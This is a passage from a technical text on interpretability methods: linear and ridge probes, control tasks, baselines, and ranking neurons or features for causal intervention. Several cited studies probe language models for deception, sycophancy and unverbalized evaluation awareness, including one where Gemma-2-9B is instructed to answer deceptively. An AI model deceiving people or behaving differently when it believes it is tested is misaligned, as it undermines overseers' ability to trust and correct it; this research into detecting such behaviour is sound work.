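All three common methods produce a weight vector w, and the probe's score for an activation a is w · a + b.

**Logistic regression** turns the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w · a + b))) and minimises

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ|w|²

where y is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the others. The penalty λ keeps the weights small.

**Ridge regression** predicts a numerical target f, such as a year, by minimising

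Σ (w · a + b − f)² + λ|w|²

With λ = 0, this is ordinary least squares.

**Difference of means** subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

It needs no training and has no penalty to choose.

Logistic regression is often the best classifier, but the direction that classifies best can differ from the one along which the concept changes the activation. Suppose the means of true and false statements differ by (2, 0). Another feature, unrelated to truth, varies along (0.6, 0.8), so that within each class the variance is 4 along that direction and 1 at right angles to it. The best classifier divides the component of (2, 0) along each of these two directions by the variance in that direction. The component along (0.6, 0.8) shrinks from 1.2 to 0.3, and the component along (0.8, −0.6) stays at 1.6. The resulting direction, (1.46, −0.72), is 26 degrees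 away from the difference of means.

This direction is Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds it, given unlimited data and equal covariances in both classes. The tilt helps the probe read truth by reducing interference from the other feature. But editing an activation along the tilted direction also changes the second coordinate, which truth does not affect.

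They measured the consequences by shifting LLaMA-2's activations along each direction while the model judged whether Spanish words had the stated meanings. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treated false statements as it normally treats true ones. With probes trained on the statements about cities, logistic regression scored 0.13 on the 13B model and difference of means scored 0.77, although their classification accuracies were similar. On the 70B model, logistic regression scored 0.55 and difference of means 0.58, but logistic regression did better at shifting true statements toward false (0.99 against 0.89).

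Bajwa and Poesio compared logistic regression and difference of means on three concepts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression was better for detecting the concept and difference of means was better for steering the model. The result was reversed for sycophancy, with difference of means better for detection and logistic regression better for steering, which they attribute partly to the data. Since neither method was better in every case and both take little compute, it makes sense to fit both and test them by intervention.

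### How the penalty changes a regression probe

Most experimenters use the penalty λ to improve predictions on new data. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that λ can also determine whether a regression probe points along a direction the network uses.

Their argument starts by subtracting the means from the activations and the target, which removes b. It then describes the activations by their principal directions. These are axes at right angles to one another, chosen so that the coordinates along them are uncorrelated across the dataset. Let z_j be the coordinate of example j along one of these directions, and f_j its target. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the cross terms in the squared error cancel, and one can find the weight w on this direction separately by minimising

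Σ (w z_j − f_j)² + λw²

The derivative is zero when w(Σ z_j² + λ) = Σ z_j f_j. Dividing both sums by the number of examples n gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

where the covariance is between the coordinate and the target, and the variance is that of the coordinate.

A direction unrelated to the target will still have a small covariance with it in a finite sample. If the coordinate along that direction has standard deviation σ_v and the target has standard deviation σ_f, this chance covariance is typically about σ_v σ_f/√n. With λ = 0, the probe's weight on the direction is this covariance divided by the variance σ_v², or about σ_f/(σ_v √n), which grows without limit as σ_v shrinks.

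Take 8,000 examples, a target with standard deviation 1, and two principal directions:

| | Noise direction | Signal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.01 | 2 |
| Covariance with the target | 0.00011 (typical) | 1 |
| Weight with λ = 0 | 1.1 | 0.25 |
| Weight with λ = 10,000 | 0.00009 | 0.19 |

The penalty adds λ/n = 1.25 to both variances. This is less than a third of the signal direction's variance of 4, but 12,500 times the noise direction's variance of 0.0001.

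Without the penalty, the noise direction has 95% of the squared weight but hardly affects the predictions, because it typically contributes only 1.1 × 0.01 = 0.011 to the score, compared with 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 from the signal direction. It affects an intervention much more. Suppose the source and base activations differ by 4 along the signal direction and by 0.02 along the noise direction. Swapping the component along the probe's direction then moves the signal coordinate by only about 0.2, or 5% of the way to its value in the source. With λ = 10,000, the swap moves it almost the whole way.

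As the ridge penalty λ grows, the probe's weights become proportional to the covariances between the activations and the target, so a direction unrelated to the target gets almost no weight, even if its variance is high. For a target with only two values, these covariances are proportional to the difference between the class means, μ₊ − μ₋. Increasing λ therefore turns the probe from Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) at λ = 0 towards μ₊ − μ₋.

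#### Tests on two networks

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B and on a small transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream. The small transformer's training data came from a random process that moves between three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The best prediction of the next symbol depends only on each hidden state's probability given the symbols so far. These three probabilities are the probe's target, and the experimenters could calculate the correct output for any set of them. They shifted the activations to represent new probabilities and compared the network's output with the correct output for those probabilities.

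For Llama-2-7B, the probe's target was a person's year of birth. The experimenters gave the model 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and read the residual stream in layer 8 at the last token of the name. They then replaced one person's component along the probe's direction with another's and checked whether the model predicted the second person's decade of birth. The intervention loss is the squared difference between the predicted decade and the second person's decade.

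The comparison includes distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns its directions from the outcomes of such interventions. For DAS, the probe loss is the loss of a linear readout fitted after the directions are learned.

| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
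| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

On both networks, the least-squares probe predicted the target best, but intervening along its directions had almost no effect. On Llama-2-7B, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Ridge and DAS roughly halved that loss, so even they gave only partial control over the predicted decade.

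Testing on held-out data revealed the bad least-squares probe on Llama-2-7B. Its loss rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's loss barely changed (0.27 to 0.28). The same test did not reveal the problem on the small transformer, where the least-squares probe was inert even though its held-out loss was 0.00043, less than a tenth of the ridge probe's 0.0049. The amount of data per coordinate probably explains the difference. Llama had 8,000 prompts for 4,096 coordinates, or about two per coordinate. The small transformer has 9,840 possible sequences of up to eight symbols for 64 coordinates, so overfitting is less of a problem.

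Sampling noise can't explain the main result on the small transformer, because its dataset contained every sequence of up to eight symbols. More than 90% of the least-squares probe's squared weight lay on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. Emneby and colleagues do not settle why this direction covaries with the target. The variance along it may be rounding error, since layer normalisation fixes the mean of its output coordinates, which leaves one direction with no real variance. If so, dropping such directions before fitting would remove part of the problem.

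The ridge results also depend on how the experimenters chose λ. They fitted about a dozen probes with different penalties and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss, a method they recommend. Anyone who uses it should choose λ on one set of base and source pairs and report the result on another.

The theory covers regression on continuous targets, but most probes are logistic. Logistic probes are sensitive to the penalty too. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time, and listed the 30 features with the largest probe weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every penalty they tried, but the list changed almost completely between the unpenalised probe and the one with the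 strongest penalty. Of the features on either list, only 7% were on both. Accuracy therefore can't show which penalty gives the more faithful direction, and neither can this comparison of the lists.

### When a nonlinear probe computes the concept

Suppose a network stores two facts, A and B, on separate units as 1 or −1, and the concept is whether they are equal. No straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so a linear probe fails. A probe with a small hidden layer can score 100% by learning to compare A and B itself, even if the network never compares them.

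Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, is a similar case. Researchers first needed nonlinear probes to recover whether each square was black, white or empty. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes work if the labels are "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player to move. Ownership and whose turn it is together determine colour, which is the same kind of combination as A and B. Other labels are therefore worth trying before a more complex probe.

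A linear probe can also fail because it reads the wrong tokens. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares probes that predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its activations during reasoning. A linear probe reached 32% accuracy, and one with a trained attention layer reached 88%. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the attention layer found tokens where the answer was already present or the probe assembled the answer from several clues.

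### Control tasks with random labels

Even a linear probe can do well by memorising which label usually goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a language model that uses a recurrent network instead of a transformer. The probe's real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, which also works on the test set because most of the same words occur there. They call the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task selectivity.

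| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same, with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the control, so its score on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but dropout, then the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not help consistently.

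The layers also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy is higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word's label in a control task never depends on context, which makes the task relatively trivial and unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control-task accuracy fell substantially when the probe used activations from a randomly initialised model, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore most reliable for comparing probes on the same activations. Wang and colleagues extend it to numerical targets by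 subtracting the control probe's R² (the share of variance explained) from the original probe's R². If the target is a statistic of word pairs, they assign the random values to pairs.

Shuffling the labels of individual examples is a weaker check. *The Model's Tell* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.50 and 0.52 for probes trained this way. A shuffled test label has no connection to the example, so a probe will score at chance no matter how much it has memorised. This check can reveal a fault in the pipeline, such as choosing the layer on test data, but is of little use for judging the probe's capacity.

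One way to check a difference-of-means direction is to compute it from shuffled labels and test it on the real ones. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) applies this check to published directions for evaluation awareness. Directions from shuffled labels reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The test classes differed so much in wording and format that a direction with no relevant content could separate them.

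### Untrained networks and raw inputs

A control with random labels doesn't show whether training the network made any difference. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed a graph transformer that designs molecules. Their linear probes predicted molecular size with an R² of 0.996 and drug-likeness with 0.59, while control probes with shuffled labels were at chance. They then ran the same probes on a network with the same architecture and random weights. Training had raised R² by at most 0.036 for any property, and by only 0.005 for drug-likeness. Only the trained network produces useful molecules, so training must have changed something that these probes can't detect.

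One randomly initialised network is not enough for close comparisons. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, probe scores on two random initialisations of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115.

A regression on the raw inputs provides a baseline that doesn't use the network. A S and colleagues fitted the same probes to standard chemical descriptors, leaving out any that directly defined the target. With a random split, the descriptors beat the network's activations on drug-likeness by 0.026. When no molecular scaffold appeared in both the training and test sets, the descriptors did worse than the activations by 0.019. The baseline therefore has to use the same split as the probe, and a result that depends on the split should be reported for both splits.

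For text, the equivalent baseline is a classifier trained on word counts. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes to beat such a classifier by at least ten percentage points. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) adds simpler baselines that use only the prompt's length or its special tokens. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, a word-count classifier scored 0.993 on the test data for both evaluation awareness and refusal. The models may still represent these concepts, but a high probe score on that data is little evidence that they do.

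### Transfer to new contexts

A probe that reads the concept should also work on examples that share little else with its training data. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the corresponding statements about "smaller". On LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, these probes classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false with more than 95% accuracy, which they could not have done by reading a correlate of truth specific to numbers.

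Testing a probe on only one new dataset can be misleading. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, one direction had an AUC of 0.931 on one benchmark but scored below chance (0.5) on another, and its median AUC across the four benchmarks was also below chance.

When a probe fails to transfer, either it may have learned a correlate of the concept, or the network may represent the concept differently in the new context. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller", whereas in LLaMA-2-70B they separated in the same direction for both. A probe trained on only one of these sets could therefore fail on the other in the 13B model even if the experiment was done correctly.

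### Predicting activations from concepts

An encoding probe reverses the regression and predicts the activations from labelled features of the input. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) use it to compare concepts on one scale and to control for correlations between them. They fit a ridge regression from all the features to the activations and record the share of variance left unexplained. They then remove one group of features, refit, and measure how much that share rises. The rise measures what the removed group contributes beyond the others.

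In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The tasks differ in difficulty, so comparing these accuracies doesn't show which matters more to the representation. The encoding probe, which predicts activations from features, found that speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity. After the model was fine-tuned to recognise speakers, its top layers encoded almost only the speaker, although ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds from them. In BERT, removing grammatical features made the activations harder to predict even when the probe still had the words' embeddings. Word identity therefore doesn't fully account for the grammar that ordinary probes find.

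Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show why controlling for correlations matters. They trained a skin cancer classifier on images without a microscope-lens artifact, then tested it on images where the artifact was correlated with melanoma. As the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the linear probe's score for the artifact rose too, although the classifier could not have learned to rely on it. Their method, which also divides up the variance of the activations, assigned less than 1% of that variance to the artifact in the last two layers.

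Encoding probes are observational, and their results depend on which features the experimenter includes and how richly those features describe the input. The share of variance a direction explains also doesn't show how much it affects the output. In Llama-2-7B, the ridge direction that changed the predicted decade of birth had a variance of 3.83, while Emneby and colleagues measured 25,570 along the top principal component. Such a direction could easily look negligible in an encoding probe's results.

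## Ranking units by their estimated role

One layer of BERT has 768 units, which can form about 75 million different sets of three. Nobody can test every set by intervention, so experimenters score each unit and edit only those with the highest scores. The result depends on the scoring rule, and common rules can rank the same unit completely differently.

### Scores from labelled activations

The most common score is the absolute weight that a linear probe gives the unit. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) proposed this rule, along with one that needs no labels and looks for units that correlate across several networks. Raw weights are misleading if units differ in scale, because a unit with values ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight to contribute the same amount. The usual remedy is to standardise the units before fitting, by subtracting each unit's mean and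 dividing by its standard deviation. Without a penalty, this gives unit i the score

|w_i| s_i

where w_i is the weight on the original unit and s_i is its standard deviation. The only cost is fitting one probe. The order can change with the penalty, though, and a ridge probe divides the weight among units that carry the same information, so each of them ranks lower than it would alone.

**Mutual information** measures how much a unit's value reduces uncertainty about the label. The experimenter sorts the unit's values into bins and calculates

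I = Σ p(b, y) log₂ [p(b, y) / (p(b) p(y))]

over all bins b and labels y. This takes one histogram per unit and detects any relationship between the unit and the label, including nonlinear ones. But it scores each unit in isolation. If a concept depends on whether two units are equal, each of them can have a mutual information of zero.

The cheapest rule is the **difference of class means**. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, call it "probeless" and define it for any number of labels:

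r_i = Σ |q_i(z) − q_i(z′)|

Here q_i(z) is the average value of unit i over examples with label z, and the sum is over pairs of labels. The rule needs only averaging and sorting. It misses units whose spread changes with the label while their mean stays the same. It also favours units with large values, because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the residual stream, the coordinates with extreme values can rank highest for this reason alone.

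### A large weight on a unit without the concept

In 2014, Haufe and colleagues used a two-unit example from brain imaging to show that a unit can have a large probe weight without carrying the concept. Suppose the signal is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and unrelated noise is also 1 or −1. The first unit contains the signal plus the noise, and the second contains only the noise. The best linear probe has weights 1 and −1, because subtracting the second unit from the first cancels the noise and leaves the signal. The second unit therefore gets a large weight even though its value is unrelated to the concept.

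The table adds a third unit to show how far the three rules can disagree:

| Unit | Value | Probe weight (standardised) | Mutual information | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | signal + noise | 1.41 | 0.5 bits | 2 |
| h₂ | noise | 1 | 0 bits | 0 |
| h₃ | 0 without the concept, 1 or −1 at random with it | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

The third unit determines the label completely, but only mutual information detects this. The other two rules score the unit zero because its average is the same with and without the concept.

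Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, h₁ has variance 2, h₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The weights (1, −1) become (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), which correctly indicates that only h₁ varies with the signal. The result is half the difference between the class means, so for two classes this method ranks units in the same order as the probeless rule.

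However, a unit that carries no signal can still matter to the network. Suppose the network itself uses h₁ − h₂ as its result. A base input with signal −1 and noise 1 gives (h₁, h₂) = (0, 1) and a result of −1, while a source input with signal 1 and noise −1 gives (0, −1) and a result of 1. Replacing the base's h₁ with the source's changes nothing, since both are 0, but replacing h₂ changes the result to 1. Over all pairs with opposite signals, swapping h₁ changes the result's sign in 75% of cases, swapping h₂ does so in 25%, and swapping both always does.

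If the network uses only h₁, swapping h₂ has no effect. Both networks have the same activations and labels, so no ranking computed from these can distinguish them, and an intervention is needed.

### Probe quality and ranking quality

Researchers often evaluate a ranking by training a probe on its top k units and reporting the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov object that this accuracy depends on the probe as well as the ranking, so a good probe can score well even when the ranking is bad. They also object that it measures what information the units encode, which may differ from what the model uses.

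They compared the probeless rule with two rankings based on probes. One ranked units by their weights in a linear probe. The other fitted a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to each class and added units one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved classification. Their data covered grammatical attributes such as tense and gender in nine languages, and they used three layers of multilingual BERT, giving 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

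To separate the two factors, they tested both probes with every ranking, including random and reversed ones. In almost half of the combinations, proper rankings beat random ones and random ones beat reversed ones, as expected. In the rest, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own proper ranking. The Gaussian probe sometimes won this way, apparently because it memorised which words have which labels. In other cases it failed because the units' values were far from a Gaussian distribution. On small sets of units, even the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own.

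For the second objection, they edited the top-ranked units and looked at the word the model predicted. A successful edit of tense should turn "makes" into "made", not into "make" or "prepared". They therefore counted predictions with the right dictionary form but the wrong value of the attribute. Setting units to zero was almost useless for this: in most combinations, they could remove 200 to 400 units without any effect, and the errors that eventually appeared were mostly common words or punctuation. Moving the units towards the average for another label worked much better:

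h_i ← h_i + α_i [q_i(z′) − q_i(z)]

The multiplier α_i was 8 for the highest-ranked unit and fell to 0 for the lowest. The table gives the share of successful changes in the last layer at the point where editing more units stopped raising that share, with the number of edited units in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear probe | Gaussian probe | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
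| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking was best for probing small sets of units but worst for interventions, which supports the second objection. Interventions using the probeless ranking usually changed the most words and needed the fewest units. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that this ranking tends to select units the model uses.

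The comparison gives the probeless ranking an advantage, though. The edit moves each unit by a multiple of its difference of means, and this ranking gives the largest multipliers to the units with the largest differences. It therefore moves the activation further than the other rankings do for the same number of units. Ferry and colleagues' comparison with random units may have the same problem. The probeless ranking also caused the most errors unrelated to the attribute, as one would expect from a larger edit.

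### Searching for a set of units

A score for each unit doesn't show which units work well together. A **sparse probe** addresses this by minimising the classification loss with at most k nonzero weights. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues used an algorithm that can prove it has found the best set. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer neurons each time. To save computation, both methods first discarded neurons with small differences of means, which would remove a unit like h₂ above even though the best pair includes it.

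Sparse probes can also miss redundant neurons. If two neurons carry the same information, the probe needs only one, even though the other may be just as important to the model. To find both, the experimenter has to remove the first and search again.

The number of neurons a probe needs is also ambiguous. If a probe for "is an athlete" fails with one neuron and succeeds with five, the model may spread the concept over five neurons that also respond to other things, or it may have a separate neuron for each of five sports. Checking which neurons are active together can distinguish these explanations, because if each sport has its own neuron, each athlete activates only one.

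With k = 1, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were active almost only in French text. Setting such a neuron to zero raised the model's loss on French text by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A neuron can therefore detect a concept very well but have little effect on a large model's predictions.

A **learned mask** selects a set of neurons by gradient descent. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, freeze the model's weights and give each neuron in one attention or MLP sublayer a mask value m_i between 0 and 1. They train these values so that the sublayer's outputs point in similar directions for examples with the same label and in different directions otherwise. In its standard form, the loss is the average over examples i of

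−log [Σ_same exp(−d_ij/T) / Σ_all exp(−d_ij/T)]

plus a penalty on the number of neurons kept. Here d_ij is the cosine distance between the outputs for examples i and j. The first sum is over other examples with the same label, the second is over all other examples, and T controls how quickly distant examples stop counting. The mask values move towards 0 or 1 during training, so the result is a set rather than an order. The method requires a training run for every sublayer and concept.

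Lepori and colleagues tested it on a small transformer trained on two arithmetic tasks with the inputs a, b and c. Both tasks need the remainder of a after division by 29. The first also needs a remainder of b, and the second a remainder of c. Nonlinear probes could recover all three remainders in both tasks, including the one the task didn't need. Linear probes and the masks generally found only the two the task needed.

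Removing the neurons selected for the shared remainder made the transformer fail at both tasks. Removing those selected for b made it fail at the first task, but it kept some of its performance on the second. Erasing the linearly decodable information instead of removing neurons did not reveal this structure.

The mask's training objective doesn't include the model's final output, so the mask can select a neuron that helps separate the labels even if no later layer uses it. Removing the selected neurons is therefore an essential part of the method. But this step assumes that those neurons do nothing else, which Lepori and colleagues admit is unlikely to be completely true.

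### Gradients of the output

The rules so far start from the concept's labels. **Gradient-based attribution** starts from the output. With M for a quantity such as the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", the score of unit i is

G_i = average of |∂M/∂h_i|

over a set of examples. One forward and one backward pass per example scores every unit at a stage, while testing each unit directly would take a separate run for each one. The score isn't specific to any concept, because a unit that makes the model answer "True" to everything has a large gradient as well. It also describes only very small changes. Suppose a unit has the value 3, and its effect on M levels off once it exceeds 1. Its gradient is zero, but setting it to zero would still change the output.

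Tiwari and colleagues compared a gradient ranking with one based on a truth probe in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model factual statements and instructed it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". Instead of neurons, they ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder, whose weighted sum approximates the activation:

h ≈ Σ f_i d_i

Each feature i has a learned direction d_i and an activity f_i. The probe ranking scored each feature by |w · d_i|, the alignment of its direction with the probe's weights w. The gradient ranking used the average of |∂M/∂f_i|.

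The two rankings had little in common. They shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 (11%) of their top 200. The overlap of 22 is still far more than the 2.4 expected by chance.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of features by subtracting f_i d_i from the residual stream. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing features ranked highly only by the probe changed the answer on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%. The model continued to answer "True" or "False" in all cases. On held-out statements, the gap was smaller, with 12.2% of answers changing for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features.

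A further comparison used 16 features from each method and repeated the experiment with five random seeds:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest by probe alignment | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The mask performed best although its training never used the model's answers. It learned to reproduce the probe's score from as few features as possible, taking into account how active each feature was. Removing the entire probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, hardly more than removing the 16 features chosen by the mask. The truth probe's direction therefore does affect the output, and the probe ranking performed poorly mostly because of its scoring rule.

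That rule leaves out f_i. Removing a feature changes the probe's score by f_i (w · d_i), so a feature with an alignment of 0.5 and an activity of 0.1 contributes only 0.05. One with an alignment of 0.2 and an activity of 3 contributes 0.6, but ranks lower. The gradient ranking has the same problem. For a small edit, the change in M is approximately

∂M/∂f_i × (new value − old value)

and multiplying the gradient by the planned change in this way costs almost nothing extra.

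Ranking features by the absolute value of their scores also hides the direction of their effects. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the shared features, the share of changed answers rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126. The lower-ranked features pushed the output in the opposite direction, so removing them partly cancelled the earlier effect. Keeping the sign of each score would let an experimenter edit the two groups separately.

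It is also unclear whether the shared features represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 of these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take this consistent direction as a sign that the features are causal. But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so the removal changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, a less striking difference. Features that promote the answer "True", whatever the statement, could produce the same pattern.

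### Attention heads ranked by direct intervention

When there are few enough components, an experimenter can edit each one instead of using the gradient. Each attention sublayer has several heads, which move information between positions in different ways, and a model has far fewer heads than neurons. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) ranked heads by whether they respond to a problem's abstract structure or its particular content.

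One of their problems is "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around", after which the model has to state where the painting is. Changing "North" to "South" alters the relation and the correct answer. Changing "painting" to "mountain" alters only the content. For each of their problems, they wrote three variants of each kind. They ran the model on the original, replaced one head's activation with its activation on a variant, and calculated

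Δ = LD(original) − LD(original with the replaced head)

where LD is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. Averaging Δ over the variants and problems gave every head an abstraction score and a content score, and they ranked heads by the difference between the two.

Studdiford and Lupyan then set the highest-ranked heads to zero and measured how closely the model's answers still matched people's. People also make mistakes that depend on the content, and do worse with a nearby painting than with a distant city. In Gemma-4-12B, removing even a few content heads reduced the match, whereas removing abstraction heads had less effect than removing random ones. The top 15 models combined showed the same pattern. They conclude that content-sensitive heads are responsible for the models' human-like answers, although the models also encode the abstract relations.

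A strength of this design is that both rankings come from interventions on the same problems and differ only in what the experimenters changed, much like Ferry and colleagues' comparison of object membership with token identity. The random control is less convincing because content heads tend to be in earlier layers, so removing them may disrupt more of the later computation. Removing random heads from the same layers would test this. The scores also average positive and negative changes, so a head that raises LD for one object and lowers it for another could score near zero despite being very sensitive to content.

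### Whether neurons are good units to rank

All of these rules start from a list of candidates, and researchers disagree about whether individual neurons belong on it. The main argument against including neurons is superposition. In an early layer of a Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that respond to the phrase "social security" but also to many unrelated phrases. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the team examined. A ranking could correctly select all three neurons, but editing any of them would also affect the other phrases.

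Learned features are meant to avoid this problem. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* calls uninterpretable neurons a "serious roadblock" and proposes breaking groups of neurons down into features instead. Directions taken directly from the data can also be better than neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained AlexNet, an early image classifier, more completely than neurons did and were easier for people to understand.

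Several studies in 2026 supported using neurons as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, so tracing a computation through neurons need not involve more units. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer seemed to consist of arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture and reports that with ordinary improvements, and no change in size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

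In November 2026, Goodfire followed this with measurements on a language model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the selected experts to zero for each token, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Automatically written descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, though the comparison passages were random text, which is relatively easy to distinguish from text that activates the neuron.

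The sparsity result depends on which neurons one counts. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that Goodfire left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. Including its neurons raises the share kept from about 8% to 18%. inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These figures are for predicting text in general, and a single concept may need far fewer neurons. But they suggest that a fixed number of top-ranked neurons may capture less of the computation in a larger model.

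*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows programme also from November 2026, examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of the same fixed vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and contributes "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

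They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent something related to the fact. Editing only the top-ranked neurons may therefore leave the answer unchanged.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without training on labelled examples. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but they steered the models about as well as trained methods. An experimenter who already has labels therefore has good reason to use a probe for detection and to consider neurons alongside trained methods for intervention.

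The best units to rank may also differ between stages. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, partly because the residual stream needs compression more and because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, it makes sense to rank neurons in the hidden layer of an MLP and directions in the residual stream, which also fits the argument about privileged bases.

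*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a single vector, trained to steer a language model towards four different tasks depending on how strongly it is added to the activations. The paper also reports pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards a third, unrelated one. Scores for individual directions therefore can't predict what a set of them will do, so the experimenter has to test the selected directions together, at the strength of the planned edit.

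## Choosing the stage: residual stream, MLP input or MLP output

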